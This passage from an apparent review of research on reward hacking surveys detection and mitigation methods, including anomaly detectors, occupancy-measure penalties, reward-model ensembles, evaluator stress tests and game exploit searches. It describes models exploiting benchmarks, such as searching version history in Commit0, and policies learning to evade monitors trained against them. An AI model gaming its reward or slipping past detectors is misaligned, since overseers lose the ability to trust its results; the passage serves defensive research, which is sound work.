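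Suppose two policies run for 200 days. One matches the trusted policy except on ten days, when its distance from it is 0.6. The other is at a distance of 0.1 every day. The first has a mean distance of 0.03 and a range of 0.6, while the second has a mean of 0.1 and a range of 0. A detector that uses the mean therefore gives the second policy a higher anomaly score, and one that uses the range reverses the order.

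In the COVID task, the larger policy differed from the trusted one mainly by tightening restrictions earlier, which may involve only a few decisions. That would explain why the range worked well there and the mean did not. Where the range did worst, the problematic policies may have differed from the trusted one more consistently. A developer who doesn't know what the exploit looks like can't tell which summary to use.

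The choice of trusted policy may also matter. In the task where cars stop merging, the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units. Larger policies that merged properly may still have driven quite differently from it, which would have raised their anomaly scores too.

The samples are also small. The first merging task in the table has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs. An AUROC of 81.0% therefore means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly, and one more would have added almost five points.

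### Comparing situations instead of actions

Two policies can choose almost the same actions and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrates this with the insulin simulator, using a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin. The trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step, so a detector based on the mean distance between actions would give it a low anomaly score. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range.

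Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of time it spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence, which is the average of μ_new/μ_trusted − 1 over the situations and actions of the new policy. If the new policy spends 10% of its time on one situation-action pair and the trusted policy spends 0.1%, the ratio is 100, and that pair adds 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 to the χ² divergence but only about 0.46 to the KL divergence.

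This measure comes with a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the trusted policy's behaviour. If gains are in standard deviations, also measured under the trusted policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (2 − 1.2) = 1. If the divergence is 16, the bound falls to −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give such a bound.

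The guarantee has two important limits for unseen exploits. First, a developer needs an estimate of r, which depends on the true reward. Second, if the new policy does anything that the trusted policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. This happens with many new exploits, but also with any honest solution that involves new behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the divergence as a training penalty rather than to detect reward hacking. In the insulin simulator, the trusted policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), while a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty scored −599.0. The best penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the trusted policy. The best penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. To estimate the divergence, the researchers trained a second network to tell which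 of the two policies a situation came from. A detector could use the same kind of network to score individual situations.

### Outliers inside a reward model

For chatbots, the proxy is often a *reward model*, a network that learns to score responses from people's choices between them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for exploits by examining the reward model's internal representation of each response. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an *information bottleneck*, which means it is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The trusted baseline is a set of the chatbot's responses from before reinforcement learning.

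They measure how far a new response lies from this baseline with the *Mahalanobis distance*. If s is the response's representation, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the baseline, then

D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)).

The formula measures distance relative to how much trusted responses vary in each direction. Suppose they vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 10 in the second. A response 5 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 5, while a response 5 units away in the second has a distance of 0.5. Miao and colleagues flag a response if fewer than 1% of baseline responses would be that far from the mean, assuming a normal distribution. With two dimensions, the cutoff is a distance of about 3.03, so they would flag only the first response.

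The share of flagged responses stayed low early in reinforcement learning and later rose sharply, as responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking appeared far from the baseline. The newer method can test a single response, whereas the original version, *InfoRM* (2024), grouped responses into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest baseline response.

In a reward model without the bottleneck, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. GPT-4 used a list of known problems, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. The experiments therefore show that familiar exploits are outliers in this representation, but an unfamiliar exploit might not be, particularly if it differs from honest responses only in information that the bottleneck discards.

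### Comparing groups of agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) replaces the single trusted policy with a comparison between groups, such as different models on the same benchmark. A language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out details such as file names. The program places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of one group's actions. A person reads examples from the areas where the difference is greatest.

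This method found an exploit in the Commit0 benchmark that its designers did not know about. In Commit0, agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a software project, but the project's version history still contained the original. A cluster of actions that searched this history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 points each, although the cluster had not stood out for them.

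An AI judge might have missed this exploit. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it classified the search as a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

In tests on three benchmarks, a reviewer following Hodoscope's order would reach a confirmed exploit within about four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 for a random order. The method works less well if every group uses the exploit equally often, or if the exploit appears in too few rollouts to form a cluster.

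Developers can also compare rollouts within a single training run. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for outliers, and gives the detector a cluster of rollouts with an adjustable share of honest ones. If that share is small, the honest rollouts become the outliers. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes searching groups of rollouts for suspicious passing solutions and for nearly identical code that received different grades. AI judges then examined whether successful solutions had exploited gaps in the tests.

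### When an invention looks like an exploit

All these methods measure how unusual a policy is, and a legitimate new strategy can be just as unusual as an exploit. In the COVID task, for example, the larger policy tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call this a better strategy. Pan and colleagues count it as reward hacking because their true reward includes the political damage from imposing restrictions before people can see the need for them.

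The policy's actions, and therefore its distance from the trusted policy, are the same under either view. *AI Finds A Way* describes an exploit as effective but unintended, and a record of behaviour doesn't show what the designers intended. Zhong and colleagues accept this limit and leave the decision to a person.

When a task has a correct answer, hidden tests can help distinguish inventive solutions from reward hacks, because an inventive but correct program should pass them. However, some honest programs in *EvilGenie* (2025) also failed such tests because they worked on the visible cases but not the hidden ones.

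Audits can supply it too, even when they are partial. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, the task was to replace the digits in a sequence, and the checker tested only the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. When an auditor checked a quarter of the accepted answers and training used the results, 95.2% of answers were correct.

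Another approach is to examine how a success came about. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the example of a diamond in a vault with cameras. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief replaces it with a convincing fake, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. ARC proposes finding an explanation for the normal cases and checking whether it still applies to a new one, however ordinary or strange that case looks.

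This question separates some inventions from exploits. A strange but correct program passes its tests for the normal reason, which is that it works, while a program that rewrites the tests does not. The question would not settle the COVID case, because early restrictions do reduce infections in the normal way, and the problem is a downside that the proxy leaves out.

ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, so experiments have used simpler substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. They built detectors from the models' internal activity on easy, correctly answered questions. Like the Polynomaly detectors, these worked on some tasks and failed on others. For Llama 3.1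 8B, the average AUROC on every task outside arithmetic was below 0.8 and often close to chance.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and measure how well the model still predicts its original output. If this rises and falls with its performance on trusted examples, the same mechanisms probably produce both. Otherwise, they flag the output. On language models with planted *backdoors*, hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour, the AUROC was at least 0.98. Backdoors are easier to detect than many reward hacks, because a model that special-cases a test may rely on the same programming skills it uses in honest work.

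### When almost every flag is false

Over half of the policies in Polynomaly are problematic, but exploits may be far rarer in practice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rollouts contain an exploit. A detector that catches 80% of exploits and flags 5% of honest rollouts would flag 8 exploits and about 500 honest rollouts, so only about 1.6% of its flags would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common exploits are.

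GPT-5.4 had similar rates in *Terminal Wrench* when it could read the agent's reasoning. Without the reasoning, its detection rate was 44%, and at that rate about 4 of 504 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at an 80% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

The problem is harder to fix when honest rollouts that invent new solutions look as unusual as the exploits. If there are 50 such rollouts, the detector will flag about 40 of them, or five for every exploit it catches, and raising the threshold will remove flags on both at the same rate.

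A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it also catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, both will flag about 6 exploits and 25 honest rollouts, so about one shared flag in five will be correct. If both detectors flag unfamiliar behavior, their errors will probably overlap and the improvement will be smaller.

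The detector can still save a lot of work for someone who needs only one example of an unknown exploit. A reviewer reading the 508 flagged rollouts in random order would reach the first exploit after about 57 on average, compared with about 909 without the detector. If the reviewer recognises the exploit, they can then describe it and search for other cases directly.

### Training against the detector

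Besides reading a detector's flags, developers could subtract its score from the reward, so that training removes unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues suggest this but warn that the policy will then optimise against the detector. An exploit with a low score will receive more reward than one with a high score, so training may replace obvious cheating with cheating that the detector misses. Such cheating could look like the insulin policy, which makes small changes to each action but has a large effect on the patient.

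One reply is to keep the detector out of training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a detection signal's weaknesses depend on whether training optimises against it, developers use it as a fixed filter, or investigators use it afterwards. Keeping the detector out of training reduces the pressure to evade it but doesn't remove it, because developers who discard flagged policies and train again will still end up selecting policies that pass.

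Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is another reply, because its bound holds however the policy was trained. If a policy scores well on the proxy and its χ² divergence is low enough, its true reward must have improved. In practice, though, a neural network estimates the divergence, and the policy could learn to exploit that network's errors.

Two studies also suggest that training against a detector can work. Miao and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty, and GPT-4 rated the resulting chatbots above those trained without it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a monitor that reads a coding model's internal activity. They prepared it before reinforcement learning, when the model showed effectively no reward hacking. Training guided by the monitor kept hacking near zero even at twice the original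 duration, and the model honestly passed more unseen tests than after unguided training.

However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to describe the exploits in advance. Another language model wrote examples of honest programming and of cheating, based on known flaws in the test software, and the monitor learned to distinguish them. The experiment shows that a policy doesn't always learn to evade a fixed monitor, but it doesn't test whether the policy would turn to an exploit the monitor had never learned about.

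Detectors that read internal activity can also miss a model that has learned to cheat while its activity looks normal. Keenan and colleagues' method doesn't rely on activity patterns, and it still worked on models that had learned to disguise them. But those models had learned to evade other detectors, and a policy trained directly against this method would be a harder test.

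## Reward models that register their own uncertainty

An exploit often works because the reward function gives a high score to behaviour that nobody has evaluated. Developers can try to fix this in the reward itself by estimating how reliable each score is and lowering the reward when the score is doubtful. An agent would then gain less from an exploit, even one that nobody had described.

### Why scores fail far from the data

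A chatbot's reward model learns from comparisons, in which people choose between two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of such choices, the probability that a person prefers response B to response A is

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

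The training comparisons determine scores only for the kinds of response they contain. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ on other responses. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest models trained to judge summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

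Optimisation selects for the errors behind these disagreements. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average. Reinforcement learning goes further by also changing which responses the policy writes. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models' rankings of a policy's summaries diverged as training went on, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. The proxy reward can then keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

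### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers also write reward functions by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat such a function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, which is the one they have in mind. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in situations that occur there, but poor evidence for any others. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves a similar ambiguity about situations that no demonstration covers, but inverse reward design makes the ambiguity useful, because it can make a robot cautious.

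In their example, a designer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward function has no penalty for it.

Let v be the weights that Alice wrote for the types of terrain, and w the weights she really wants. Let f(v) be the average number of cells of each type that a robot optimising v crosses in the training environment. The method assumes that

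P(v | w) ∝ e^(β w·f(v)),

where w·f(v) is the true reward for that robot's behaviour, and a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then converts Alice's choice of v into probabilities for w. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in f(v) is zero whatever Alice writes, and the true lava weight drops out of the formula. If the robot starts with no assumption that links lava to other terrain, every lava weight remains as plausible as it was before Alice wrote anything.

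Suppose the robot earns 20 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and a longer route takes eight steps across dirt. The robot treats three possible values for crossing the lava as equally likely.

| True value of crossing the lava | Reward for lava route | Reward for dirt route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0, as Alice's reward implies | 16 | 12 |
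| +10 | 26 | 12 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally chooses the lava route. So does a robot that maximises its average reward over the three possibilities, because the lava route averages 16. Uncertainty therefore doesn't protect the robot unless it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. This is the dirt route, which yields at least 12, while the lava route could yield as little as 6.

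In their simulations, lava made up about 5% of the test maps, and cautious robots entered it less often than literal ones. One version of the test modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed about every cell in training. Later, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target, while the other's matched grass. Alice could have based her reward on either sensor with the same results in training, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

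In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each cell. The method still worked well when Alice fitted her reward directly to the measurements. It worked less well when she first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to give lava one of those three labels and sometimes labeled it as target.

Cautious planning has the same weakness as anomaly detection. If the unfamiliar cell contained a pot of gold instead of lava, the robot would make the same calculation and still take the long way round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also requires the set of rewards it considers to include one close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values and considered only rewards that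 are linear in those values, probably none of those rewards would describe what Alice wants.

Inverse reward design can also treat as intended an exploit that the designers overlooked in the training environment, although it can guard against loopholes that appear after they write the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the method's assumption that the written reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment. Suppose the boat game's designers wrote their reward for a course that already contained the circle of power-ups. An agent optimising that reward would circle, so the method would treat circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

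### Penalising disagreement

Developers can estimate the uncertainty of a learned reward with an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained with different random seeds. The models' scores should differ more where the training data leave the correct score unclear.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. A third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

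reward = mean − λ × variance.

The table applies these rules to four invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that one model overrates | 6.0, 1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Better answer of an unfamiliar kind | 5.0, 1.0, 4.0, 1.5, 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.85 |
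| Exploit that all five overrate | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The mean ranks the exploit that one model overrates above the ordinary answer, while both cautious rules rank it below. But the cautious rules also rank the better, unfamiliar answer below the ordinary one, and they barely change the score of the exploit that all five models overrate.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a large reward model in place of people. It labelled the comparisons used to train five smaller reward models, and its scores also served as the true reward. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

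In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy, because the policy could still benefit from one model's large error. Ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% with clean ones.

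In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, the ensemble's disagreement grew during training to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when the reward included a penalty for disagreement.

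These results cover errors that the small models make and the large one does not. If the large model overrated some kind of response, the experiment would count that response as good.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They tested five-member ensembles, some with shared pretraining and others with varied pretraining. Summaries chosen by the ensemble with varied pretraining beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. Varied pretraining also made overoptimisation rarer in reinforcement learning.

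Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors, and the policies learned to exploit them. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists and people had preferred them no more often than they had rejected them. When a policy trained on people's preferences between summaries, its summaries doubled in length. When it trained on factual accuracy instead, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, so there were fewer details that could be wrong.

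Disagreement gave no warning partly because of how neural networks extrapolate. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the models may have learned that longer is better. A policy can then write summaries far longer than any in the data, and every model will score them too high. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data. An entirely new exploit is likely to be far from the data.

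A larger ensemble does not solve this, because averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, the trained policy converges to the one that suits their biased average.

A measure of uncertainty that needs less computation may not solve the problem either. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles need extra memory and computation, and seeks an estimate that developers can add to any single trained reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other methods may fail as ensembles do unless they account for how far a response is from the training data.

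The choice of evaluator also affects how much overoptimisation an experiment reveals. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced the larger reward model with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the same comparisons, they found more reward hacking. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same errors as the ensemble.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

Penalising disagreement makes doubtful behaviour less attractive but doesn't establish whether it is good. In *ReQueST*, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, a person judges the behaviour before any agent tries it:

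1. An agent explores at random, and the researchers use the recordings to train a model of the environment.
2. A program uses this model to generate imagined behaviour that would be informative to ask about.
3. A person labels each step of the behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. An ensemble of reward models trains on the labels, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.
5. An agent acts on the learned reward.

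The program generates queries according to four criteria.

| Query | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees most | Questions that the existing labels leave open |
| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Exploits that the reward models score as good |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Mistakes about what is unsafe |
| Behaviour least like earlier queries | Areas that no label covers |

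A query about the behaviour with the highest predicted reward doesn't depend on disagreement among the models in the ensemble, so it can expose an exploit even if they all overrate it. A penalty for disagreement cannot do this.

One experiment used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower-left corner, and the demonstrations led from there to the goal without going near the trap in the upper right. In the final test, the agent started in the upper-right corner and had to go around the trap.

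The goal was above and to the right of the starting point, so the reward model wrongly extrapolated from the demonstrations that going even further in that direction was good. The first queries about high-reward behaviour therefore placed the agent in the upper-right corner. The simulated user labelled those positions neutral, which corrected the error before an agent could exploit it.

After further queries, the reward model identified all the unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with methods that limited queries to situations an agent had reached in the training environment. Those methods learned to identify none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

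ReQueST provides the information that demonstrations lack. In the grid with the button, it could show a person an agent pressing the button, even though no demonstrator had gone near it. The person's judgment would also be a form of decoupled feedback, because no agent would have to actually press the button.

The most useful type of query depended on the task. On the map, removing the queries about disagreement hurt performance, but removing any other single type did not. In a car-racing game, the queries about low-reward behaviour mattered most, because ordinary driving gave the reward model few examples of the car leaving the road.

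The map was also an unusually favourable test, because the simulated user labelled every position correctly and the program could ask about any position. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge behaviour in complex tasks with long-term effects, such as managing public transport.

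The model of the environment may be the main obstacle to detecting an unseen exploit. A model trained on recordings of ordinary Q\*bert games would have no examples of the scoring bug to learn from, so ReQueST would never generate a query about it. Searching the full environment avoids this problem because that environment contains the bug.

### Recent uses of disagreement

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method for finding a reward model's mistakes. It generates poor responses that the model scores highly, then adds them to the model's training data. Adv-RM produced such responses even for state-of-the-art reward models, and training on them made later reinforcement learning more stable and improved its results.

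Adv-RM can find an exploit that nobody has described, because it needs only a high score and a sign that the response is poor. That sign comes from an ensemble of reward models, so Adv-RM may miss a response that all of them overrate. In the table of invented responses, it could find the exploit that one model overrates but not the one that all five do. It also needs about three times as much compute as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

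*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also uses disagreement among people. The method trains several networks to predict the long-term reward for each action and collects several annotators' ratings of it. The more the networks or the annotators disagree, the less weight the agent gives to the reward. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and kept safety violations near zero when Singha added noise to the ratings.

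The annotators in these experiments were simulated. The method also assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement, and an exploit that is overrated with little disagreement violates that assumption. In the grid, if the button always gives a reward of 10, networks trained on that reward will probably agree about the button's value after enough presses. From then on, only disagreement among the annotators could reduce the agent's incentive to press it.

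### Testing what a score depends on

A reward model may also be unreliable if its score depends on something irrelevant, whether or not other models disagree. Akter, Shihab and Sharma test for this with the *Evaluator Stress Test*, which they describe in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026). For each response, the test creates five versions with a different format but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. It creates another five with altered content but the same format. If F is the average drop in score when the format changes, and C is the average drop when the content changes, the test calculates

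G = F / (F + C)

(with a tiny constant added to the denominator) and flags the response if G is above 0.6.

In one example, a clear summary has an F of 0.08 and a C of 0.15, so G is about 0.35 and the summary passes. A repetitive summary full of bullet points and headers has an F of 0.31, but its C is −0.12 because its score rises when the content changes. Its G is about 1.6, which is above the threshold but outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. G can be read as a share only if both changes lower the score.

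Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with a check on the response's reasoning and a tracker of whether an AI judge's scores still correlate with human ratings. On 1,200 responses that people had labelled, about 71.7% of the combination's flags were correct (its *precision*), and it caught 75.2% of the exploits (its *recall*). Without the stress test, precision fell to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%. The paper's headline figures, 74.2% and 78.6%, match its results for summaries judged by GPT-4, the task on which the combination did best.

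The stress test misses most exploits that survive a change of format, such as confident false claims, flattering agreement and invented citations. On 150 examples of each, it caught only 12% to 18% on its own, while the tracker caught 67% to 71%. The tracker doesn't need a description of the exploit, but it needs human ratings that reflect the true quality of the responses. The stress test needs someone to decide in advance which irrelevant features to vary.

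The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test on reinforcement learning agents in games and simulations. The same figures appear in an earlier preprint by the same researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which describes six other detectors and no stress test. The later paper's appendix describes those six detectors again, so the figures are weak evidence for the stress test. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which developers usually cannot measure directly.

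The errors in those experiments are still relevant to unseen exploits. Akter and colleagues examined 50 exploits that the detectors had missed, and 26% were new types that their taxonomy did not cover. Of 50 false alarms, 42% were legitimate exploration. In one, a simulated cheetah tried running backwards early in training, which eventually made it 12% more energy-efficient.

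## Searching for exploits before deployment

Before releasing a product or starting a larger training run, developers can also search for exploits by training an agent to score as highly as it can and studying what it does. Unlike ReQueST, this search runs in the real environment, including its bugs. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues used this method at Electronic Arts to find exploits and bugs in several types of game (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

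### Why the best exploit hides the others

Ordinary reinforcement learning is good at finding one exploit but poor at finding several, because it makes the behaviour that earns the most reward more common. The policy then produces fewer of the alternatives it could have learned from, as happened in the maths experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a pre-release version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalie and ran the training 20 times from different random starting points. In nine runs the agent learned to score with a snap shot from the left of the goal, and in eleven with a backhand from the right. Unless someone changed the goalie, more runs would probably have produced the same two strategies.

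### Three ways to keep searching

A search can reward behaviour for being new, reward a mixture of newness and success, or stop rewarding exploits it has already found. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical behaviours: exploit A, which the search has already found; exploit B, which it has not; and C, which is strange but useless.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | Novelty | Reward + novelty | Reward + 2 × novelty | Reward after withdrawing it from A |
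|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, known exploit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, unknown exploit | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| C, strange but useless | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |

Selecting on reward alone picks A, and selecting on novelty alone picks C. B cannot win at any novelty weight, because it beats A only when the weight is above 1.33 and beats C only when the weight is below 1.2. Once A stops earning reward, B wins.

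*Novelty search* rewards behaviours for differing from earlier ones and ignores the task's own reward. It describes each behaviour by a few numbers, such as where a robot stops in a maze, and scores it by its average distance from the most similar behaviours so far. If a robot stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from the three nearest earlier stopping points, its novelty is 2. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that novelty search beat searching for the goal directly in maze and walking tasks, because progress towards a goal can lead into a dead end. However, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and that the hardest part is describing behaviours so that a program can compare them.

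*Quality-diversity* methods look for many solutions that are both good and different from one another. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) lists several, including a weighted sum like the one in the table and competition only between similar solutions. The second could preserve B, which would not have to beat A or C. But many of these methods need a person to choose the features that make solutions similar. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ones that train many policies at once often produce policies that look identical when some strategies earn far more reward than others.

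Zhou and colleagues instead trained one policy at a time and withdrew the game's reward from attempts that resembled earlier policies. They measured resemblance by adding up −log p for every action in an attempt, where p is the probability an earlier policy gave that action. For an attempt with five actions, the total is about 0.5 if the earlier policy gave each action a probability of 90%, and about 11.5 if it gave each 10%. With a threshold of 5, only the second attempt would earn the game's reward, while the first would earn a reward for becoming less predictable. Six rounds on a hard StarCraft II map produced six visibly different winning strategies.

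This measure works in any game, but it may reward tiny changes in action that don't affect the strategy. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) uses another definition of "different" and proposes rewarding behaviour that is unexpected, not just unseen. Every search for unseen exploits depends on such a definition, and a poor one can exclude an exploit that nobody expected. The search also needs a person or test that can recognise the exploit when it appears.

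### RAID and the two-metre rule

Fuchs and colleagues chose a definition that game testers could understand and adjust. Their method, RAID, repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90% of its attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record their average shot position and most common shot type as its strategy.
3. Add the strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of attempts.
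4. Train a new agent, which earns nothing for a goal if a listed strategy has the same shot type and a position within 2 metres.

If the list contains a snapshot from a certain spot, a snapshot from 1.5 metres away earns nothing, but one from 3 metres away earns the full reward, and so does a backhand from the original spot. Testers can also begin with their own list of, for example, scoring methods they want players to use or exploits they have not yet fixed.

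In ten rounds, which took 14 hours on one computer, RAID found both strategies from the 20 ordinary runs and eight more. Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in hours-long sessions. The experiment used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The agents had no examples of the exploits, but the designers already knew them, so the experiment tested whether RAID could rediscover known exploits.

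A longer run of 30 rounds took 48 hours and became less productive as it went on. Only three of its last 11 rounds produced a strategy good enough to add to the list.

### When the definition of "different" fails

The definition described a strategy by its shot, and the program recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck. Some agents soon scored without shooting, so the program at first failed to record their strategies. Fuchs and colleagues had not expected such goals, and they say that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

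Averaging the shot positions created another gap. One agent shot from two different places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around the average. Later agents could still earn reward by repeating those shots. If an agent shot equally often from two places 6 metres apart, the average would lie 3 metres from each, so RAID would exclude an area from which the agent had never shot and leave both of the places it used.

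The rule can also count different exploits as one if they end with the same type of shot from nearly the same place, even if they fool the goalie in different ways. A smaller circle would separate more of such exploits, but the search would then use more rounds on slight variations of a known strategy.

Chance also affects the results. Two RAID runs with different random seeds each found a strategy that the other missed. If an exploit disappears from the results after a developer changes the goalie, the change may have fixed it, or the new run may not have found it, so testers still have to try the old exploit by hand. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because testers have no particular exploit to try.

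### Recognising what the search finds

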